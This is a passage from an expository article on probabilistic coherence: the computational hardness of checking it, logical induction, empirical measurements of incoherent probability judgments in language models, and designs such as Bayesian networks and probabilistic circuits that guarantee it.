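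Garber considered an alternative in which coherence is a goal that a reasoner approaches as it learns more logic. He rejected it partly because it seemed to imply nothing definite about the reasoner's credences while it is still learning. Logical induction, described below, is largely an answer to that worry.

### Too many worlds to check

Even without difficult mathematics, coherence takes a lot of computation as the number of claims grows. If n events can each happen or not, independently of the rest, there are 2ⁿ worlds. Three events give 8 worlds, 30 give about a billion, and 100 give about 10³⁰. The linear program for guaranteed profit has one constraint per world. Andrews notes that a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of events and worlds. But the number of worlds is exponential in the number of events, so the running time can still grow exponentially as events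 are added.

A cleverer method might avoid listing the worlds. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied how far this is possible. Their problem is to decide, given a list of claims built from simple ones with "or" and "not" and a probability for each, whether any distribution over the worlds matches all the probabilities. In an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, A has a probability of 0.8, B has 0.3, and "if A then B" has 0.6. If "if A then B" means "not A, or B", its probability can't exceed 0.2 (for "not A") plus 0.3 (for B), or 0.5, so no distribution matches.

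Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that the general problem is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

A solution is quick to check because it can be short. A distribution over all 2ⁿ worlds would take too long to write down, but linear programming theory guarantees that if any distribution matches the probabilities of m claims, then so does one that gives nonzero probability to at most m + 1 worlds. Listing at most 101 worlds and their weights is therefore enough to show that 100 credences are coherent.

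A Dutch book can show that credences are *in*coherent. It is short, with one stake per claim, but the bettor must check that it wins in every world. Finding the bettor's worst world is also a hard problem. It is a version of *maximum satisfiability*, in which each claim has a weight and the task is to choose truth values that maximize the total weight of the true claims.

A special case shows that the coherence problem is hard. If every credence is 1, the credences are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

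Coherence can be hard to check even when satisfiability is easy. If each claim joins at most two simple ones, a computer can quickly decide whether all the claims can be true together. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that checking whether probabilities for such claims are coherent is still NP-complete. They take the problem of whether three colours are enough to colour a network of points so that no two linked points match, and turn it into the question of whether a set of credences is coherent. The set has a credence of 1/3 in each of "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" for every point, and a credence of 1 in the claims that no point has two colours and that no linked points share one.

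If these credences are coherent, some world has positive probability. The colours of each point exclude one another and their credences sum to 1, so that world is a valid colouring: every point has exactly one colour, and no two linked points share a colour. Conversely, rotating the three colours in any valid colouring produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings a probability of 1/3 reproduces the credences. So a fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for whether three colours suffice.

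These results concern the worst case. The problem is tractable, for example, when each claim involves at most two simple claims and the links between the simple claims form no loops.

### Being coherent without checking

A system doesn't have to check its credences if the way it produces them guarantees coherence. For example, it could pick one possible world and assign credence 1 to every claim that is true in it and 0 to every claim that is false. For combinations of simple claims, this method is fast and coherent, but useless for forecasting.

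The difficulty returns once the system has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose its credences are coherent and it never gives 0 to something possible, as Shimony's stricter standard requires. Its credence in a complicated combination of claims is then above 0 exactly when that combination can be true. Checking its credences would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, so the system can't answer every question quickly unless P = NP. The argument depends only on the system's answers, so it applies whether coherence comes from a built-in structure, a correction step or training.

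A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the relevant table entries gives the probability of a world. For 30 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three arrows pointing to it, the tables need at most 240 probabilities instead of a billion, and they always define a coherent distribution. But to find the probability of one event, a program may have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of worlds.

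Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. His proof encodes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of combined claims can all be true together, as a network. Each simple claim becomes a fair coin toss, further variables record whether each combined claim is true, and a final variable is true only if all the combined claims are. The final variable has a probability above 0 exactly when the claims are satisfiable, so a program that could always calculate that probability quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly. Designers can restrict a model's structure to make inference fast, or they can approximate. But if a program approximates each answer separately, the answers may be incoherent, even though the distribution they approximate is coherent.

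Extra computing time would not make a reasoner coherent about all of arithmetic. If a program gave coherent credences to every sentence of arithmetic, with the standard axioms certain, someone could go through the sentences in order, accepting each sentence or its negation, whichever had the higher credence in combination with everything accepted so far. That combination would always have a positive credence, so the accepted sentences would never contradict one another or the axioms. This procedure would mechanically settle every sentence of arithmetic consistently, but Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can do this.

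### Coherence on a few claims at a time

One response is to require coherence only within small groups of claims. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* considers bettors who can combine bets on at most k logically related claims. Such a bettor can make a guaranteed profit only if the probabilities for some group of k or fewer claims are incoherent by themselves. For fixed k, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of claims. With 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group of three needs a linear program with at most eight worlds. These checks are fast as long as someone already knows how the claims in each group are related, which may be hard to establish for mathematical claims.

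The election agent from earlier shows what pairwise checks can miss. Its credences are 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B", where A and B exclude each other. Every pair is coherent:

| Pair | What coherence requires | The agent's credences |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | They sum to at most 1 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| A, "A or B" | A is no more probable | 0.5 ≤ 0.6 |
| B, "A or B" | B is no more probable | 0.3 ≤ 0.6 |

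A bettor limited to two claims therefore can't guarantee a profit, but one who can use all three makes 0.067 per unit staked.

Raising k catches more incoherence, but no fixed k catches all of it. Suppose five judges sit in a ring and each votes yes or no. For each pair of neighbours, a system gives a credence of 0.9 to the claim that their votes will differ. Going once round the ring, the vote must change an even number of times to get back to where it started, so at most four of the five claims can be true. Coherent credences would sum to at most 4, but these sum to 4.5. A bettor can sell the system a ticket on each claim for 0.18 that pays 0.2 if the claim is true, collecting 0.9 in total and paying out at most 0.8. Yet any four of the claims can be true or false in any combination, so checking four or fewer at a time reveals no incoherence. For any higher limit, a large enough ring with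 an odd number of judges gives the same result if the credences are close enough to 1.

Partial coherence still improves accuracy. If some group of k or fewer claims fails its coherence check, moving to the nearest credence assignment that passes all such checks improves the total Brier score in every world. The proof is the same as for full coherence, because the set of passing assignments is convex and contains every world. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* concludes that a system with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level, and also trains language models against bettors of this kind.

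### Logical induction

Another way to weaken the Dutch book criterion is to limit the bettors' computing time instead of the number of claims they can combine. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and revising them as proofs accumulate.

A market runs for an endless series of days, and anyone can buy or sell tickets on any sentence at prices equal to the reasoner's credences. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems, like a community of mathematicians adding proofs to a database. On any given day, it has ruled out some ways of assigning true and false to the sentences, and the rest remain plausible.

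The bettors are computer programs called *traders*. On day n, a trader has computing time polynomial in n to work out its trading strategy. Its orders can depend on the prices but must vary continuously with them. For example, if a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader might buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, in amounts proportional to the price difference.

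A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that is still plausible at the time. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the deductive process outputs a proof, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent. After that, every ticket is worth 1, so the trader gains 0.5 a day without risk.

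The trader can profit even from sentences that no one will ever prove. Suppose the axioms can settle neither of two sentences but imply that at least one is true. A trader that buys ten tickets on one at 0.2 and ten on the other at 0.3 spends 5. Once someone proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the tickets are together worth at least 10.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader of this kind exploits the market. A reasoner that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion is weaker than immunity to Dutch books because it tolerates any finite loss. An agent can misprice a digit of pi once and still satisfy the criterion, but it fails if it keeps making a mistake that a fast program could detect.

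#### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. A trader's orders depend on the prices, and the reasoner has to choose prices that the trader can't profit from. For some sentences, this would be impossible if traders could react abruptly to prices. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5. A trader that bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at every other price would always profit.

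Requiring the trader's orders to change continuously with prices solves this problem. If a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there is then some price in between at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many sentences at once. It guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the map doesn't move. Here the map raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't make money in any world.

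The construction combines all the traders into one. It lists every efficient trading program, brings in more of them each day, and gives each one a budget that caps its losses. It also shrinks the trades of programs further down the list so that the combined losses stay bounded. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the reasoner searches for prices close enough to the fixed point that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ. These gains never add up to more than 1, so neither the combined trader nor any of its members can exploit the market.

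#### What the criterion guarantees

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying it at low prices and selling it at high prices. In the limit, the prices are fully coherent. Every theorem has a price of 1, every sentence the axioms disprove has a price of 0, and every sentence they neither prove nor disprove has a price strictly between 0 and 1.

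A simple program could eventually get every theorem's price to 1 by starting all prices at 0 and changing each one to 1 when a proof appeared. A logical inductor can also give theorems high prices before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. The claim that its output on n is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down but slow to verify. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof will not arrive for an enormous number of days. If it didn't, a trader could keep profiting by buying tickets on these claims cheaply and waiting for the proofs.

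The digits of pi are an example with no such pattern to find. Let the nth claim be that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and let the positions of the digits grow so fast that nobody can calculate the nth digit by day n. Suppose no efficient method can pick out a subset of these claims that is true more or less than a tenth of the time. Then the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1. If it stayed at 0.2, a trader could profit by selling tickets at that price and paying out on about one in ten, waiting for proofs about earlier digits before risking much more. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of that claim moves to 0 or 1.

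The inductor also learns how the claims are related. Each digit has ten claims, one for each value from 0 to 9, and exactly one is true. Once n is large enough, the prices on day n of the ten claims about the nth digit sum to nearly 1, even though the reasoner still doesn't know which is true. The same holds for any linear inequality relating claims that a program can generate efficiently. This provides an account of how a reasoner's credences should be related before it knows all the logic, which Garber's alternative lacked.

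#### Its limits

These guarantees hold only once n is large enough, and no theorem gives a practical limit on how large n must be. Someone could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, or choose the first million days' prices at random, and the market would still satisfy the criterion provided the later prices did. A logical inductor may therefore assign incoherent prices to the ten possible values of a digit for as long as anyone is likely to use it.

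A better algorithm can't remove this problem entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every theorem, a deadline after which a logical inductor will keep the theorem's price close to 1. If such a rule existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable. It would search for a proof while checking the sentence's price after the deadline. Eventually it would find either a proof or a price that is too low, but no program can decide provability in general.

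The known construction is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by brute-force search while accounting for an ever-growing list of trading programs. It has no way to prioritize claims, so a user who urgently needs the probability of one claim can't direct computation to it. Garrabrant and colleagues call the construction "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

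## How coherent are language models, and where does their incoherence come from?

Language models give incoherent answers even about a few simple events whose relations a person could work out on paper. Most tests use events like these, so they don't require coherence about every digit of pi, which nobody can expect from a reasoner with limited time. How incoherent the answers are depends heavily on the model and on how the tester asks the questions.

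### Early measurements

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather in England. For each pair, they asked separately about A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A but not B" and "B but not A". They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent, such as the credence in A, plus the credence in "B but not A", minus the credence in "A or B". The models' sums were not zero, and they were further from zero when more terms were added than subtracted. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people. Within each family, the larger model was more coherent.

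A pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose a model has coherent underlying credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in "B but not A" and 0.8 in "A or B". If each answer moves a fifth of the way from the credence towards 0.5, the model answers 0.5, 0.34 and 0.74. The first two answers add up to 0.84, which is 0.1 more than the third. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models behave like someone who estimates a probability from a few remembered cases and hedges because there are so few.

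*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks for models that forecast real events, along with a method for correcting the answers. The researchers counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving probabilities of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the checks that reworded a question without changing its meaning.

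### Fifteen models and fourteen events

Each of these checks covers one kind of relation. Andrews and Sarkar instead calculated the guaranteed profit from a whole set of related answers. They showed each model an unnamed stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about its return on the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

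The guaranteed profit per unit of total stake averaged 0.002 for the most coherent of the 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. For an average stock and date, GPT-OSS-120B's answers could be made coherent without changing any of them by more than about 0.2 percentage points, while at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's answers had to change by about 20 percentage points.

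Even the small figure is too large to come from rounding, which at four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The profit also varies across the 100 combinations. A bettor could make at least 0.001 on 48 of them and at least 0.01 on six.

The other models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All were less coherent on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee greater coherence. But each model used its provider's default reasoning setting, and a different setting might have changed the ranking.

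The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequencies would expect a score of about 0.205, so there was little room to do better. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

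Andrews and Sarkar ran their further tests only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one test, they gave the model the history of two stocks and asked about 14 events for each stock and 16 combinations, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises slightly. Including the combinations raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's score in the main test.

Some increase was to be expected, because adding questions can't reduce the measured incoherence. The researchers therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four single-stock events and four combinations. In one version, the four combinations added up to one of the single-stock events, and in the other they did not. The guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher in the first version. The difference was about 0.002 when the combinations linked two days instead of two stocks.

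Remarks with no bearing on the forecast increased the same model's incoherence, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The researchers added one of seven notes from the person asking. Incoherence rose most when the note said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even mentioning that morning's coffee, or a phone battery at 70%, increased incoherence by a statistically significant amount.

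Relevant information had mixed effects. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent. Telling it to count those returns itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company.

### Other systems and newer models

Measured incoherence also depends on how the tester reads off a credence. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied to a text and whether it did not apply. When they used the probability of "yes" as the first word of the reply, the credences in a claim and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122. The first-word credences usually added up to less than 1, so the model rejected both the claim and its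 negation in 196 of 480 cases. The written ones tended to add up to slightly more than 1.

Li and colleagues put the same questions to Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev was off by only 0.064, and its errors were concentrated where it was unsure. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that answer questions about images, comparing their answers before and after some of the options are merged. In five models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, the average violation was between 0.16 and 0.28 on questions where every option got less than 0.5, and between 0.03 and 0.09 where one option got at least 0.9. A system that answers near 0 or 1 can be only slightly incoherent as long as it picks the right side each time, so a low incoherence score may only reflect confidence.

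Jev did much worse with longer lists of options. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked it to sort short texts, such as customer requests, into broad categories and separately into 50 to 150 specific ones. The probabilities of the specific categories within each broad category should add up to the probability of that broad category. Making them match would have required moving 22% to 35% of the probability, depending on the dataset. For Laya, a similar system with about 421 million parameters, the figure was 42% to 69%. Laya's software adjusts its confidence according to the number of options, which may explain part of its result.

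*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* applies the same idea to populations. For example, a model's estimate of support for a policy among all adults should equal the weighted average of its estimates for men and for women. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* repeatedly splits the groups in two and reports widespread violations in leading models.

Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, report that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left this incoherence unchanged.

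Potash tested seven newer models in October 2026. In each problem, the model had to infer something, such as whether a news source was careful. Potash measured the gap between the model's direct answer and its own weighted average over the possibilities. The gap is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and near 50% a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some questions in three ways to separate lasting incoherence from sensitivity to wording.

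| Model | Average gap | Part that persisted across wordings | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

(The last two columns come from a subset of the questions and give more weight to large gaps, which is why the persistent part can exceed the average.)

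The two most coherent models were within two percentage points of their own averages. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scattered around coherent values as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would reduce its gap. Gemini's answers were off in the same direction each time. The part of the gap that persisted across wordings was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the samples were too small to rule out a persistent gap for the other models.

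All seven models nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. They were also close to coherent on the simpler problems that gave every number and required only a calculation. When a claim had several linked parts, some models were incoherent even with every number given, and DeepSeek's errors on these problems persisted across wordings. The largest gaps came when problems asked about such claims and described the probabilities in words. Gemini's average gap on these was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

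### Coherent text, incoherent answers

A language model's probabilities for *text* are coherent by construction. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. The possible replies to a prompt can be treated as possible worlds, so the probability that a reply begins with "yes" or "no" is exactly the sum of the two separate probabilities.

But these are probabilities of replies, not of the events the replies describe. A model's answers to separate questions are consistent with each other only if it has learned to treat them as descriptions of the same world.

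Coherence over strings doesn't even guarantee sensible updating within one context. Suppose a model is given a series of coin tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. It then generates that toss itself and predicts the one after, giving heads 0.8 if it generated heads and 0.5 if it generated tails. Its expected probability for heads on the second prediction is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, higher than the original 0.6 although the model has received no outside information. This violates the martingale property. The model's probabilities for strings are still coherent, since they imply a probability of 0.6 for heads on the next toss and 0.68 on the one after, which would be reasonable if the order of the tosses mattered.

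In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested models for this property. They found violations in three experiments and concluded that models do not learn from examples in a prompt by Bayesian updating. One of the checks by Paleka and colleagues tests a single step of the same kind. It compares a model's credence in a claim with the weighted average of its credences in that claim given that another event happens and given that it doesn't. The o1-mini model failed this check on 47% of questions from forecasting sites and 45% of questions based on news articles.

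### Does the architecture rule out coherence?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that incoherence follows from the way language models work, whatever their size. The argument begins with a model whose probabilities for "yes" and "no" are perfectly coherent. For two mutually exclusive claims, A and B, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". A program then has to turn these probabilities into words. If it always picks the most likely word, the model answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B", which cannot all be right. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the model will sometimes give contradictory answers to the same question.

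Some philosophers accept such answers as reasonable guesses, and a user can avoid the problem by asking for a probability. Goldstein therefore extends the argument to numbers. Suppose the model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities to report:

| Set of probabilities | Weight the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
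| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each set is coherent. The most likely answers for A and B are "30%" and "40%", both from the first set. But the second and third sets both give 30% for "A or B", and together they have more weight than the first. The model therefore answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". If it trades at these prices, a bettor can sell it one ticket on A and one on B for a total of 0.7, buy a ticket on "A or B" for 0.3, and keep 0.4 whatever happens.

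The incoherence comes from choosing the most likely value separately for each question. A weighted average of coherent assignments is always coherent, but a set of values chosen separately may not be. Goldstein notes that a person who was unsure between the three sets would average them and arrive at 0.21, 0.25 and 0.46, which are coherent. A program could do the same with the model's probabilities for each number. The same network would then give coherent credences, so the argument counts more against one way of getting answers from a network than against the network itself.

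Goldstein's argument also depends on two assumptions. One is that the model's probabilities for "yes" fit together across questions. Tests by Li and colleagues show that Qwen3.8-27B's do not, so a real model can be incoherent independently of Goldstein's argument. Goldstein replies that a model could avoid his result only if its probabilities failed to fit together in a very particular way, and that this would make it worse at predicting text.

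The other assumption is that the model's probability remains spread over several possible numbers. If one set of probabilities had a weight above 0.5, its number would be the most likely answer to every question, and the answers would be coherent. Goldstein argues that training prevents this. People disagree about probabilities, so a model that predicts their writing well must spread its own probability over several numbers.

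That is plausible for pretraining, but developers also train models by reward. Goldstein sets this aside as irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities for words, yet reward changes which probabilities are best. Suppose a developer rewards a model for a low Brier score, and the chance of A given what the model knows is 0.21. Always writing 0.21 gives an expected score of 0.166, while choosing at random among 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 with the weights in the table gives 0.173. The reward therefore favours a model that always writes the average.

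At least one current model seems close to this kind of certainty. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, with random sampling, and it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of them. Averaging the repeated answers made them only slightly more coherent, so variation between its answers can't explain most of this model's incoherence. Goldstein's argument shows how a system that imitates text can become incoherent, but not that every language model must.

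### Does the training objective cause it?

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy attributes language models' incoherence to pretraining. He proves that a model can predict its training text as well as possible and still be incoherent across contexts.

Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text, and one always asserts a claim that the other always denies. 80% of the first author's text is formal, and 80% of the second's is informal. When the claim comes up in formal text, the first author is writing 80% of the time. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one.

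A bettor can ask the model about the claim informally and buy a ticket on it for 0.2, then ask formally and sell the ticket back for 0.8. The bettor gains 0.6, or 0.3 per unit of total stake, whether or not the claim is true. In general, if each author writes in their usual style a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the time, the bettor gains ρ on each pair of tickets.

The model's answers are coherent within each style. In a formal context, for instance, it gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2. Pretraining scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the two predictions, so more text or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 0.8 and 0.2. Dragonevskiy measured a similar pattern in small models, which were nearly coherent within one question format but not across two.

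Style is evidence about who is writing, so a rational predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but points out that when people use the model to answer questions, a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, and the model can't learn this from pretraining. The mistake is to treat a prediction of what someone would write as a credence about the world.

This reply works only for irrelevant changes of wording. If someone asks in Norwegian whether it will rain tomorrow, the language is evidence about which country they mean, and a good forecaster should take it into account. Somebody has to decide which contexts should get the same answer, and Dragonevskiy leaves this to whoever deploys the model.

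Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. This is right for a model trained purely to imitate. If developers instead score the model's credences against the truth with a proper score, and style is unrelated to whether a claim is true, the best answer is the same in both contexts. Training could then in principle make the answers agree without comparing them. This would require questions with known answers, and in Dragonevskiy's experiments a penalty of this sort did not by itself reduce the disagreement between formats.

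### What happens when the questions come together?

The third diagnosis is that models could be coherent, but the way testers ask the questions prevents it. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events to GPT-OSS-120B in a single request, its incoherence fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what remained. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. But asking about two less closely related events together made the model less coherent than asking about each alone. So the improvement seems to come from including the events that constrain an answer, not just from asking several questions at once.

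A study of GPT-5 fits this explanation. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reused 78 questions that psychologists had asked Americans before the 2020 presidential election. The questions were about whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states. GPT-5 answered them 553 times, each time in the role of one of the original participants.

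The model's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state summed to 1 with an average error of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people. But in 18.8% of cases, it gave a combination of events, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, a higher probability than one of its parts. People did this in 58.5% of cases. The model also gave an "or" claim a lower probability than one of its parts in 18.7% of cases, compared with 57.5% for people.

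GPT-5 could see its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave a probability for the second candidate in a state, it could still see its answer for the first. By the 14th question, it could no longer see any of those six answers, and most of the questions about combinations were still to come. This may be why it did so much better on the first kind of check. The design can't confirm this, because combinations are also harder to judge and the instructions asked for first impressions.

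Goldstein's argument in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* applies to questions asked in separate sessions. He accepts that a model that can see its earlier answers could give later answers consistent with them. He suggests that each conversation might then amount to a separate agent with its own beliefs.

That suggestion points to a weakness in the elicitation diagnosis. A model given all 14 events can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them up, which shows that it can do the arithmetic but not that its probabilities for the stock were stable beforehand. It might give a different set of coherent answers in another session, or after a remark about someone's phone battery, and a bettor could then profit from the difference between the two sets. Comparing complete sets of answers from differently worded requests would test this.

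Wording doesn't explain all of the incoherence, because Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku remained incoherent in Potash's test however he phrased the questions. The best explanation of the evidence is that pretraining does little to connect a model's answers across contexts, but the model can connect them when related questions appear together. Users who ask one question at a time don't supply those related questions. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events before answering, even when nobody has asked about them.

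## How can coherence be built into a system?

When a language model answers questions one at a time, nothing ensures that its answers are coherent with one another. The surest remedy is to store a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of the relevant events, and to calculate every answer from it. The answers are then coherent even if the stored probabilities are inaccurate. Other methods constrain only a network's last layer, have a language model write a formal model that does the arithmetic, or correct answers after they are produced. These methods offer weaker guarantees but work better on unanticipated questions.

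### One distribution behind every answer

Suppose that turnout affects the election from the earlier sections. A Bayesian network for this has one arrow, from turnout to the winner, and two tables. The first table gives high turnout a probability of 0.6. The second gives the first candidate, the second candidate and everyone else probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if turnout is high, and 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 if it is low. Multiplying the matching entries from the two tables gives a probability for each of six worlds, such as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for high turnout and a win for the first candidate. Every answer is the sum of the probabilities of some of these worlds, so the answers must be coherent.

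With many variables, there are too many worlds to add up. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes such models as often easy to represent but "hard to run". The computation needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the network's *tree-width*, which roughly measures how tangled its arrows are. Most neural networks that generate images or other data have a similar problem. They define a joint distribution, but nobody can use it to calculate an exact *marginal*, which is the probability of some events with everything else left open. A program has to approximate each marginal, and the approximations may not cohere.

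A *probabilistic circuit* avoids this by restricting how the distribution is put together. It is a network with three kinds of node. Leaves hold simple distributions, usually over one variable each. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take a weighted average of theirs. The circuit must also meet two conditions:

- *Decomposability*: the inputs to a product node never share a variable.
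- *Smoothness*: the inputs to a sum node all cover the same variables.

The election circuit has a sum node at the top, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Each input to the sum is a product of a turnout leaf and a winner leaf. In the first branch, the turnout leaf gives high turnout a probability of 1, and the winner leaf has probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the second, the turnout leaf gives low turnout a probability of 1, and the winner leaf has probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Turnout and the winner are independent within each branch, but not in the weighted sum.

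To answer a question, each leaf returns the total probability of the values that the question allows. A leaf for a variable that the question doesn't mention returns 1. The products and sums then do their usual work:

| Question | High-turnout branch (weight 0.6) | Low-turnout branch (weight 0.4) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the first candidate wins) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B (the second candidate wins) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
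| A or B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, with high turnout | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The answer for "A or B" has to equal the sum of the answers for A and B, because each winner leaf adds its probabilities for the two candidates and the weights higher up apply equally to all three questions. A conditional probability takes two passes, one for the joint probability and one for the probability of the condition, and the first result is divided by the second. For example, the probability that turnout was high, given that the first candidate wins, is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72.

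Both conditions are needed for a single pass to give the right answer. A product node that multiplies two winner leaves, each holding 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, breaks decomposability. The products for the three possible winners sum to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, but a single pass totals each leaf first and returns 1 × 1 = 1. If the low-turnout branch lacked a turnout leaf, it would break smoothness. It would then also contribute to the high-turnout worlds, so the six worlds would sum to 1.4, but a single pass would still return 1.

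Peharz shows that in a circuit that meets both conditions, computing a marginal takes time proportional to the number of connections, provided that the leaves can supply their own marginals. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, note that computing marginals is in general #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Peharz's result is consistent with this and the other hardness results for coherent reasoners, because the time depends on the size of the circuit, and some distributions that fit into a small Bayesian network need an exponentially large circuit.

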